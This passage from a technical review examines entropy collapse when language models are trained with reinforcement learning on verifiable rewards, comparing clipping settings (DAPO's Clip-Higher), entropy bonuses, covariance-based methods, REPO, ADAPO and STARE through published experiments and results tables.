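Clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops receiving gradient at 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the bound is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so training can push it to 0.999. Clipping likewise sets no effective upper limit for any token that starts above 0.83. When a correct answer contains a rare token, training can therefore raise that token's probability only slightly, while the probabilities of the common tokens around it can rise freely. As evidence, *DAPO* reports that the tokens clipped at the upper bound had an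 average probability below 0.2.

The bound resets with each batch, so it slows the rise in a rare token's probability without stopping it. If the probability rose by the full 20% in every batch, it would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches. In practice this would take much longer, because the sampler seldom draws a token that rare.

DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, leaves $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2 and raises $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28. The rare token's probability can now reach 0.0128 in one batch, and 16 batches at the limit would raise it to 0.5. In DAPO's runs, the change raised entropy and made the answers more varied. DAPO keeps $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ unchanged because raising it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero, leaving fewer tokens to sample from.

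The higher bound also lets some tokens that are already likely gain more probability. A token at 0.7 could previously rise to 0.84 in one batch and can now rise to 0.896, and reinforcing a likely token lowers entropy. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to a uniformly higher bound in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*. They chose which tokens near the bounds kept their gradients and found that, with a positive advantage, tokens with a probability above 0.7 lowered entropy and those below 0.3 raised it. Wang and colleagues' experiments showed the same directions. Clip-Higher can still raise entropy overall because rare tokens reach the upper bound far more often than likely ones.

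### What DAPO's ladder of gains measures

DAPO's developers trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with integer answers. Each batch contained 512 prompts with 16 answers each, and they split these 8,192 answers into 16 mini-batches, one per update. They tested the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and averaged the score over 32 runs. Starting from GRPO, they added one change at a time and kept all the earlier ones.

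| Configuration | AIME 2024 score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering (ignores truncated answers) | 36 | 6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | 2 |
| + soft overlong punishment (penalises answers near the length limit) | 41 | 3 |
| + token-level loss (averages over all tokens) | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling (keeps only groups with both correct and wrong answers) | 50 | 8 |

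DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning on the same base model reached 47 with twice as many training steps. The step-by-step results are good evidence that the full set of changes works, but they do not show that Clip-Higher is worth 2 points and dynamic sampling 8, because each gain depends on the changes already in place. If two changes fix the same problem, the improvement is attributed to the one added first. Clip-Higher may also have contributed to the gain measured when dynamic sampling was added last, because more varied answers leave more groups with mixed results for dynamic sampling to keep. Measuring each effect properly would require adding each change separately to plain GRPO, and also removing each one separately from the complete method.

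The smaller steps could also be partly luck. Repeating the test 32 times averages out chance in the sampled answers, but not differences between training runs. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Park, Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times under each of three clipping settings. Across the three runs of each setting, the average AIME 2024 score had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.5 points. If DAPO's runs varied as much, a gain of 1 or 2 points from a single run would be weak evidence of improvement.

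Chen and colleagues compared Clip-Higher with GRPO using two 7-billion-parameter models and six mathematics benchmarks. Clip-Higher scored higher in all twelve comparisons, though the margin varied widely. On AIME 2024, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 24.4 to 30.5, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 15.9 to 16.5. Clip-Lower, the counterpart for the lower clipping bound, scored below GRPO in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

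### The two bounds have opposite effects

Park and colleagues worked out what each bound does to entropy. They began with the derivative of GRPO's clipped term with respect to the importance ratio $\rho$:

$$A + \max(-A, 0)\,\mathbf{1}[\rho < 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}] - \max(A, 0)\,\mathbf{1}[\rho > 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary update. The other two cancel it for tokens that have passed a bound in the direction of their advantage. The change in entropy therefore also splits into three parts: the effects of the rewards, lower clipping and upper clipping.

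Whether each clipping bound raises or lowers entropy depends on which tokens it clips. In the three-token case from the previous section, reinforcing the 10% token with an advantage of 1 raises entropy by about 0.32η. Once the token's probability passes 0.12, the upper bound blocks the update and prevents any further increase in entropy. An advantage of −1 lowers entropy by about 0.32η, until the token's probability drops below 0.08 and the lower bound blocks the update. So if the clipped tokens are mostly unlikely ones, upper clipping makes entropy lower than it would be without clipping, and lower clipping makes it higher.

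Unlikely tokens reach the bounds sooner. Suppose a position has only two possible tokens and the sampler drew one with probability $p$. A small step changes that token's log-probability by about $2\eta A(1-p)^2$. This is $1.96\eta A$ for a token at 0.01 and $0.02\eta A$ for a token at 0.9, so the rare token's probability changes almost a hundred times as much in relative terms. Park and colleagues prove that both effects have the expected signs, with high probability, when one token holds nearly all of the probability. Language models are often in that situation. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave a single token at least 90% of the probability at 78% of the positions it visited on GSM8K, and after 360 training steps it did so at 92%.

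#### Random rewards

To separate the effect of clipping from that of the rewards, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a coin flip as the reward for each answer. The advantage is then independent of the tokens, so the covariance described in the previous section is zero on average. They sampled eight answers per prompt, made 16 updates per batch and averaged the entropy curves over three random seeds.

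With both clipping bounds at 0.2, entropy fell even though the rewards contained no information. It rose when the researchers removed the upper bound and kept the lower one. The gradient noise that Huang and colleagues describe cannot explain this rise, because removing the upper bound lets more updates through, and the added noise would lower entropy if anything. Entropy also fell under equal bounds in small Llama and OLMo models.

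The researchers ran a control on a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B with random weights, whose next-token distribution is close to uniform. Its entropy varied by only about 0.00005 nats over 30 passes through the data. They take this to confirm that the bias comes from the uneven distributions of pretrained models. The control is weaker than it looks, because a uniform distribution has maximum entropy, and small updates near that maximum hardly change entropy in any case.

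#### True rewards

With real correctness rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removing the upper bound again left entropy higher than keeping both bounds, and removing the lower bound left it lower. But entropy now fell over time even without the upper bound, a setting that had raised it under random rewards. The rewards evidently lowered entropy more than the lower bound raised it. Removing upper clipping therefore slows the collapse but doesn't remove its underlying cause.

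In a second experiment, Park and colleagues measured the effects of clipping in a single update. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for one update on a batch, then made four copies of the model, optimiser state and data. The copies differed only in their second update, which used neither clipping bound, only the lower, only the upper, or both. The upper bound lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower bound raised it by about 0.0006, whether or not the other was active. Together they lowered it by 0.0009 nats, which is small, but a training run makes thousands of updates. The experiment also addresses a weakness of the proof, which treats each position as if it had its own logits, by using the full network and a standard optimiser.

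The upper bound has the larger effect partly because the importance ratio multiplies every gradient. With both bounds at 0.2, the upper bound blocks updates with a ratio above 1.2 and the lower bound blocks updates with a ratio below 0.8. For advantages and log-probability gradients of the same size, the updates blocked by the upper bound are therefore at least 1.5 times as large as those blocked by the lower bound.

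These results support DAPO's decision to leave the lower bound unchanged, since widening it would have lowered entropy. They also suggest narrowing the lower bound, which DAPO did not do. Park and colleagues tried 15 combinations of the two bounds and could adjust entropy gradually, within limits. Training stayed stable at a lower bound of 0.15, but at 0.1 entropy rose sharply with all three upper bounds they used.

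They also checked whether the clipping settings changed how many problems the model could solve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO's problems and sampled 32 answers per problem on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Clipping setting | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| No upper bound | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |
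| No lower bound | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs. Without the upper bound, the model solved more problems at least once, but its average answer was no more accurate. With only three runs per setting, the 5-point gain is only suggestive. Most of the gain comes from AIME 2024 and 2025, and on the easier MATH-500 benchmark the model without an upper bound had the lower average.

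### Measurements with more updates per batch

He and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers to write long chains of reasoning. Their baseline sampled 16 answers to each of 64 prompts and made a single update, with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty. The other runs made two or four updates per batch, either by splitting the batch into smaller mini-batches or by going through it again.

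With both methods, entropy fell to very small values within a few training steps, after which the test score, an average over two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, no longer improved consistently. In the single-update run, entropy declined gradually, and the score rose more slowly but ended higher. After 2,700 steps, the model reached 69.2% on AIME 2024.

Smaller mini-batches make the gradient noisier, and that noise alone might have caused the collapse. He et al. therefore ran single-update training on batches of only 32 and 16 prompts, the same sizes as the mini-batches in the other runs. Entropy did not collapse early in either run, and both eventually outscored their counterparts with several updates per batch. They also tried a larger batch of 256 prompts, with four updates of 64 prompts each, and entropy collapsed at least as fast as before.

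The other explanation is that four updates per step move the policy further than one. All the runs used the same learning rate, so this must account for some of the difference when entropy is plotted per training step. It cannot account for all of the difference, because by step 2,700 the baseline had made as many updates as a four-update run makes in 675 steps, yet the four-update runs had lost nearly all their entropy within a few steps.

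Entropy can still collapse with a single update per batch, as it did in a run by Xu and colleagues. They used a different starting model and a higher learning rate, either of which could explain why their result differs.

These comparisons alone do not show how much of the damage comes from clipping and how much from training on outdated answers. He et al. came closer to an answer by changing only the upper clipping bound in runs with four updates per batch. At 0.2, entropy collapsed. At 0.25 and 0.265, it declined more slowly and the test score improved, so the upper bound played a large part in the collapse. At 0.28, the value DAPO recommends, entropy rose sharply and the score did not improve. DAPO worked well with that value and four times as many updates per batch, so a good setting for one model and dataset may not suit another.

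### Adaptive entropy control

More than one update per batch is sometimes unavoidable. In asynchronous training, for example, one group of processors generates answers while another updates the policy, so some answers always come from a slightly older version of the policy. He and colleagues therefore looked for a way to maintain entropy under those conditions. The traditional method is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, equal to the policy's entropy multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$.

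A fixed coefficient $\alpha$ was hard to choose. In one series of runs with two updates per batch, entropy still fell towards zero with $\alpha = 0.0001$. With 0.0005 and every larger value tested, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model broke down. The right value also depended on the data. In two runs with $\alpha = 0.001$ and otherwise identical settings, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

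Their solution adjusts the coefficient during training. If $H_k$ is the entropy measured at step $k$ and $H^*$ is a target, then

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k \le H^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } H_k < H^* \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } H_k > H^* \end{cases}$$

The stored coefficient $c_k$ starts at zero and grows by $\Delta$ at every step where entropy is below the target. When entropy is above the target, the bonus is off and $c_k$ shrinks. He et al. used a target of 0.2 nats and a $\Delta$ of 0.005. They trained Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with these values and two updates per batch, and entropy stayed mostly above 0.2 nats throughout.

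In the run with four updates per batch, adaptive control prevented the collapse and raised the test score, but entropy remained unstable. The researchers suspect that the bonus causes this instability, because it covers the whole vocabulary and can raise the probability of many tokens that make no sense at a given position. They advise against adaptive control with many updates per batch, and they trained their later 7- and 32-billion-parameter models with only one.

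## Methods that hold entropy up, and whether higher entropy helps

The most direct way to keep entropy up is to reward it. With a fixed entropy bonus, training maximises $J(\theta) + \alpha H(\pi_\theta)$ instead of $J(\theta)$ alone. At a single position, the bonus adds the following amount to the change in each logit:

$$dz_v = -\eta \, \alpha \, p_v \, (H + \log p_v)$$

An entropy bonus lowers the logits of likely tokens and raises those of unlikely ones. In the three-token case with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it raises entropy by 0.146ηα per update, where η is the learning rate and α is the bonus's weight. When answers that continued with the 70% token were correct 60% of the time and the others 50%, entropy fell by 0.0099η per update without the bonus, so an α of about 0.07 would cancel the fall. A different gap in accuracy between the tokens needs a different α, and the gap changes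 as the model learns. The bonus also weakens as entropy falls. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, it adds only 0.022ηα per update.

A fixed weight is therefore likely to be wrong for part of the run. He and colleagues saw entropy either fall towards zero or rise sharply, depending on the weight. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that entropy collapsed under plain GRPO, while under GRPO with an entropy bonus it exploded and training became unstable. The paper's method penalises drift at low-entropy positions, more strongly where the covariance is high.

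The bonus also rewards higher entropy regardless of which tokens gain probability. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shares He and colleagues' concern that the bonus can favour tokens that make no sense at a position. Suppose a model gives one token all the probability, then moves 1% of it elsewhere. Entropy rises to 0.056 nats if that 1% goes to a single alternative, but to 0.171 nats if it is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. The bonus is therefore about three times as large for the useless change.

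An adaptive bonus such as Skywork's removes the need to choose a fixed weight, but it can still favour such tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* used one to test whether a model must lose entropy to improve. The researchers measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 prompts before training and set that value, 0.37 nats, as the target. Entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of the run without a bonus. A model can therefore avoid the trade of entropy for reward that Cui and colleagues describe, at least on this benchmark.

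### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues' own repairs leave most tokens alone. A covariance is an average of products, so each token in a batch makes its own contribution:

$$c_{i,t} = \Big( \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}) - \overline{\log \pi_\theta} \Big) \Big( A_i - \overline{A} \Big)$$

The bars denote averages over the batch. Clip-Cov drops the gradients of a few randomly chosen tokens with large contributions. KL-Cov keeps the gradients of the tokens with the largest contributions but adds a KL penalty on those tokens, which holds the policy close to the one that generated the batch.

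Many of these tokens, including those that contribute most, are unlikely tokens in wrong answers, rather than the likely, rewarded tokens that the usual account of entropy collapse suggests. Suppose the average log-probability in a batch is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with probability 0.99 and an advantage of 1 contributes 0.29, while a token with probability 0.01 and an advantage of −1 contributes 4.3. Penalising these unlikely tokens does lower entropy.

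*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) found a matching pattern. In nine of their trained models, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of the positive covariance in wrong answers, but only 5% to 13% in correct ones. Intervening on a few tokens can therefore remove much of the pressure from wrong answers, but much less of the pressure from correct ones.

Both methods depend on differences in reward. If every answer to every prompt fails, all advantages are zero, so the tokens have no covariance for either method to restrain. One of Yu and colleagues' Clip-Cov runs broke down and stayed in nearly this state.

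### REPO and ADAPO

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the advantage instead. REPO (Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization) gives a sampled token $k$ the advantage

$$A'_k = A - \lambda \, (\log p_k + H)$$

The term in brackets is positive for likely tokens and negative for unlikely ones. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.96 for the 70% token in the three-token case, 1.08 for the 20% token and 1.15 for the 10% token. If $\lambda$ is the same for every token at a position, the expected update is the same as that of an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda$. REPO uses less memory than an exact bonus because it can estimate the effect from the sampled token's log-probability, whereas an exact bonus needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

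The researchers mainly tested a variant called REPO-R, which scales the correction with the size of the advantage and drops the $H$:

$$A'_k = \begin{cases} A \, (1 - \zeta \log p_k) & \text{if } A > 0 \\ A \, (1 + \zeta \log p_k) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

At $\zeta = 0.05$, a token with probability 0.01 gets 23% more reinforcement in a good answer and 23% less punishment in a bad one. For a token with probability 0.9, both changes are half a percent. A controller doubles $\zeta$ after each round in which entropy is below its initial value and halves it when entropy is above that value. If entropy stays too high, $\zeta$ turns negative and REPO-R lowers entropy.

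ADAPO (Adaptive DAPO) adjusts $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, which sets the upper clipping bound. It starts at DAPO's value of 0.28, multiplies it by 1.05 when entropy is below its initial value and by 0.95 when entropy is above it, and keeps the result between 0.2 and 0.32. Because ADAPO works through clipping, it has no effect when training makes only one update per batch.

The main test was AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model writes Python code to complete tasks in simulated apps. The models trained on 90 tasks and were tested on 168 normal and 417 harder ones. RLOO made one update per batch, and the other methods made several. The scores are percentages of tasks completed, with standard deviations over three runs. The entropy columns give the change in entropy from the initial policy to the best checkpoint.

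| Method | 8B, normal | 8B, harder | 8B, entropy | 32B, normal | 32B, harder | 32B, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 53 ± 5 | 32 ± 5 | +4% | 77 ± 2 | 61 ± 6 | −36% |
| GRPO | 46 ± 1 | 21 ± 2 | −64% | 67 ± 3 | 46 ± 3 | −57% |
| GRPO + adaptive bonus | 48 ± 3 | 26 ± 2 | −6% | 71 ± 2 | 49 ± 2 | +27% |
| REPO-R (on GRPO) | 49 ± 1 | 25 ± 2 | −9% | 73 ± 4 | 54 ± 6 | +7% |
| DAPO | 51 ± 3 | 28 ± 1 | +40% | 73 ± 4 | 52 ± 2 | +298% |
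| ADAPO | 53 ± 2 | 30 ± 2 | −2% | 78 ± 2 | 58 ± 3 | +102% |

REPO-R beat GRPO, and ADAPO beat DAPO, on every test by 2 to 8 points. REPO-R did little better than the adaptive bonus, as expected from such closely related methods. RLOO, with no entropy control, was about level with ADAPO, even at 32 billion parameters, where it lost a third of its entropy. The paper's headline scores of 79% and 71% also come from RLOO's best checkpoint, which the researchers trained with a more precise number format. The results are good evidence for controlling entropy when a batch must be reused for several updates, but they give little reason to add such a control to RLOO.

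The benefit disappeared on mathematics. On AIME 2024 with the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO and REPO-R both scored 45% and ADAPO 43%. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the methods that gained the most entropy did worst:

| Method | Change in entropy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +28% | 53% | 39% |
| GRPO | +40% | 51% | 36% |
| REPO-R | +117% | 49% | 35% |
| ADAPO | +198% | 46% | 34% |
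| DAPO | +519% | 43% | 31% |

The researchers suspect that the Qwen3 models had already been trained so heavily for AIME that little was left to explore. The researchers also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which may penalise a more random policy. The two controllers did not hold entropy near its starting value here, and the rise in entropy brought no visible benefit.

The results also depend on the starting model. When the researchers repeated the AppWorld experiment with the older Qwen2.5-32B, RLOO lost entropy quickly, but LOOP, a close relative of GRPO, did not. All methods scored between 72% and 75% on the normal tasks, and ADAPO was no better than the rest.

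### Choosing tokens or positions

Luo and colleagues based their method, STARE, on their finding that a mild reweighting should reverse the fall in entropy. STARE takes the least likely 10% of tokens in above-average answers and multiplies their weight in the loss by 1.1, but only while the batch's entropy is below 0.3 nats. They compared it with a strengthened GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one update per batch. Over 5,000 steps, GRPO's entropy approached zero and its AIME accuracy peaked at around step 1,000. With STARE, accuracy kept rising and reached 44.2% on AIME 2024, against 37.1% for GRPO. This is some of the best evidence that models could keep improving if their entropy didn't collapse. However, STARE also changes which tokens the model learns from most, so entropy may not explain the whole gain.

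The entropy threshold was essential. Without it, even a weight of 1.05 made entropy climb steadily, and weights of 2 or more made it diverge. Luo and colleagues report that entropy then settled so high that it hampered training.

PAEC (Position-Aware Entropy Calibration) applies an entropy bonus mainly at positions where several next tokens are plausible. It scores each position by its entropy among the plausible tokens and by how close the top two candidates are. It also adds a penalty if entropy at the high-scoring positions falls below a set fraction of its early level. Yang and colleagues tested PAEC on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. The most common answer among several samples was correct 41.6% of the time with PAEC and 35.5% with GRPO. The average accuracy of single answers improved much less, from 30.3% with GRPO to 32.7% with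 PAEC.

### A comparison at four updates per batch

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compared many of these methods under the same conditions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's problems and sampled 64 answers to each test problem. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Every run made four updates per batch except the one marked otherwise.

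| Method | Entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Random dropping of positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
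| Only tokens with A ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only tokens with A ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

GRPO lost nearly all its entropy and was still as accurate as Clip-Cov. The highest accuracy in the study was 45.7%, less than a point above GRPO, and came from a method that adjusts the weight of positive-advantage tokens to keep entropy near 0.2. Park and colleagues saw average accuracy vary by 1.0 to 3.1 points between runs with identical settings, so a gap this small is not evidence that the method is better.

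Entropy tracks pass@64 more closely than it tracks average accuracy. In the full set of results, the four runs that ended below 0.02 nats solved between 67.7% and 71.3% of problems at least once, while the ten runs that ended above 0.1 nats solved between 72.0% and 75.8%. Average accuracy covered almost the same range in both groups, from 42.3% to 45.5% in the low-entropy runs and from 42.7% to 45.7% in the high-entropy runs.

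On programming problems, which were not part of the training, models with lower entropy were more accurate. GRPO scored 12.4% on LiveCodeBench, Clip-Cov 7.9% and Clip-Higher 5.9%. But their pass@64 scores, which count a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds, were all between 32% and 35%. The models could solve about the same share of problems, but GRPO, which had the lowest entropy, solved them more reliably.

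#### What random dropping shows about covariance

The random-dropping run is a control for Clip-Cov that zeroes the gradients of a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens, regardless of their covariance. Entropy ended three times as high as under GRPO but far below Clip-Cov's level, while average accuracy was practically equal to Clip-Cov's. If the two methods drop similar numbers of tokens, choosing them by covariance preserves more entropy, as the covariance explanation predicts, and may help pass@64, though there is no sign that it improves average accuracy.

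It is harder to explain why random dropping raises entropy at all. For one prompt and one update on fresh samples, ignoring GRPO's length weighting, the expected gradient from reinforcing the correct answers is proportional to $\nabla_\theta P(\text{correct})$. The expected gradient from penalising the wrong answers is proportional to $-\nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong})$, which points in the same direction because the two probabilities sum to one. Dropping random tokens from the correct answers should therefore make the expected step slightly shorter without changing its direction, and entropy should fall only slightly more slowly.

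The same problem is clearer in the two runs that trained on only one sign of advantage. By this argument both should lose entropy, but it fell almost to zero in one and rose to 0.88 nats in the other. The researchers explain this by noting that likely tokens are sampled more often, but that effect cancels on average when the samples are fresh.

Clipping may explain the rest, because with four updates per batch, every update after the first uses samples from an older version of the model. The upper bound then mostly blocks reinforcement that would raise entropy, and the lower bound mostly blocks punishment that would lower it. Positive advantages therefore lower entropy on balance and negative ones raise it, so dropping some of the positive ones helps keep entropy up. If this is right, random dropping should make almost no difference with one update per batch. The covariance between advantage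 and probability would then explain the collapse that all these methods share, while the balance between positive and negative updates would matter once training reuses samples.

### Entropy and accuracy at two model sizes

Yu and colleagues tested whether the methods that keep the most entropy also produce the best models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six methods on the same 8,000 problems, generating eight answers per prompt. One method, GTPO, is a variant of GRPO designed to limit the growth of entropy. The table shows MATH500 results for most of the methods. The accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token.

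| Method | 3B, accuracy | 3B, pass@64 | 7B, accuracy | 7B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6% | 92.8% | 36.0% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 72.8% (before it broke down) | – |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 68.6% | 94.0% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

The methods' accuracy rankings did not match their entropy rankings. GTPO's entropy was close to zero after a quarter of training, yet it finished at 61.0% and 71.0%, not far behind GRPO. At 3B, Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy and the best average over five benchmarks, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. At 7B, KL-Cov had the best average, but DAPO led on MATH500.

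The study gives stronger evidence about GTPO than about how the other methods rank. It ran each combination of method and model only once. With 500 test problems, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of problems alone, and most of the gaps at 3B are no larger than that. The averages are even noisier, because they give two 30-problem AIME sets the same weight as the 500-problem set, and one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points to an AIME score. Greedy decoding is also a lenient test of a collapsed policy, because it never uses the alternatives that the policy has lost.

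Yu and colleagues suggest why the total is a poor guide. In all 12 trained models they examined, entropy per token was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones. This also held when they compared answers to the same questions, though the difference could have been chance in two models, both trained with GTPO. This fits Huang and colleagues' point that rising accuracy can itself lower entropy. Entropy can also stay high because the model is still uncertain in its wrong answers.

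They also grouped correct answers by solution strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which counts a rarely used strategy as less than a full one. Every trained model for which they report pass@64 lost some variety. GTPO lost the most, keeping 83.7% of the original number at 3B and 85.9% at 7B. Models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, although this is based on six models at one size and five at the other.

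Their data also support the formula behind Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The covariance between log-probabilities and the measured logit changes predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints. The formula therefore reliably describes how entropy changes, even though the amount of entropy is a poor predictor of accuracy.

### The case for keeping entropy during training

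Controlling entropy could still help even if final entropy is a poor predictor of performance. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* argues that the course of entropy during training matters more. It reports that two runs perform about equally well if their entropy is similar for most of training and differs only in the last steps, whereas a run with low entropy throughout does worse. Early collapse limits what the model can discover, while late collapse may only make it commit to solutions it has already found.

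One piece of evidence for this is weak. The paper plots each checkpoint's accuracy against the entropy accumulated up to that point and finds a positive correlation. But accumulated entropy grows with every training step, and accuracy usually does too, so the two would be correlated even if entropy had no effect. GTPO's results also fit the argument poorly, because its greedy accuracy hardly suffered even though its entropy was close to zero for most of the run. That run was short, however, with one pass over 8,000 problems, and exploration may matter more over thousands of steps, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

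The experiments on sequential training are more convincing. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on AIME problems and then on AppWorld, and also in the reverse order. In both orders, models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO did worse in the second stage than models trained with DAPO or REPO-R, averaged over three runs. A policy with collapsed entropy can therefore perform acceptably on its first task and still be a poor starting point for training on another.

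Training with GTPO lowered pass@64 on MATH500 from 92.8% to 85.6% at 3B and from 94.8% to 89.6% at 7B, so the trained models solved fewer problems in 64 attempts than the untrained ones. But Luo and colleagues found that STARE's pass@32 stayed above GRPO's throughout training. Pass@k matters more for a system that samples many answers and has a verifier to pick a correct one than for a system that gives each user a single answer.

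### When to intervene

Falling entropy alone is no reason to intervene if a practitioner needs one good answer per question, on the kind of task the model trains on. While the score on held-out problems is rising, an entropy bonus may do more harm than good. Intervening is easier to justify if the score has stalled with entropy near zero and much of the run still to go, if pass@k has dropped below the starting model's, or if another stage of training will follow.

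The first thing to change is the number of updates per batch. In the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going from four updates to one raised GRPO's entropy from 0.018 to 0.118 nats and its pass@64 by 3 points, but lowered its accuracy by about 1 point. RLOO's results on AppWorld are consistent with this. If the training system needs several updates per batch, or if entropy still collapses with one, an adaptive method with an entropy target is safer than a fixed entropy bonus.

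The initial entropy is a common target, but nothing shows that it is the best one. STARE did well with 0.3 nats, and in the four-update comparison Clip-Cov had the highest pass@64 at about 0.2. The method must stop raising entropy once it reaches the target, and someone has to check that it does, since entropy roughly doubled or tripled in the AIME runs with REPO-R and ADAPO despite their controllers. It is also better to intervene before entropy collapses, because a bonus has little effect on a policy that is already nearly certain. Intervening after clear signs of trouble can still work, though. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, STARE brought entropy back to its target from around step 3,500, and AIME accuracy rose with it.

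## Equal-reward groups and uneven question weights

When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage in GRPO is zero and the rewards contribute no gradient for that prompt. The same is true in RLOO, because the mean reward of the other answers is also that reward. A KL penalty can still change the policy.

These zero-variance groups are common with a verifier, which gives only two possible rewards. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the sampler draws the $G$ answers independently, the chance that they are all right or all wrong is

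$$P(\text{equal rewards}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate $p$ | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 2% or 98% | 85% | 72% |

The RLOO gradient is still correct on average, because the groups with mixed rewards make up for those that contribute nothing. But the compute used to generate the equal-reward groups is wasted, and the gradient gets noisier as fewer prompts contribute to it.

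### From low entropy to missing gradients

Entropy collapse should make zero-variance groups more common. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) studied a case where entropy was already low before reinforcement learning began. They first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B to copy example answers to 5,000 programming problems, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They saved the model at points between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each saved version with GRPO for 400 steps, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. The table gives averages over three seeds on 40 test problems. The peak is the best score during GRPO, estimated from 20 answers per problem, and the last column comes from a separate evaluation with 128 answers per problem.

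| Passes of fine-tuning | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 | pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

Developers often start GRPO from the checkpoint with the highest pass@1, but here that checkpoint ended up worst. It is less clear how much worse. The gap between the first and last rows is 32.5 points at the peak but only 4.4 in the separate evaluation. These results are hard to reconcile because the longest-trained version scores higher after GRPO than at its own peak.

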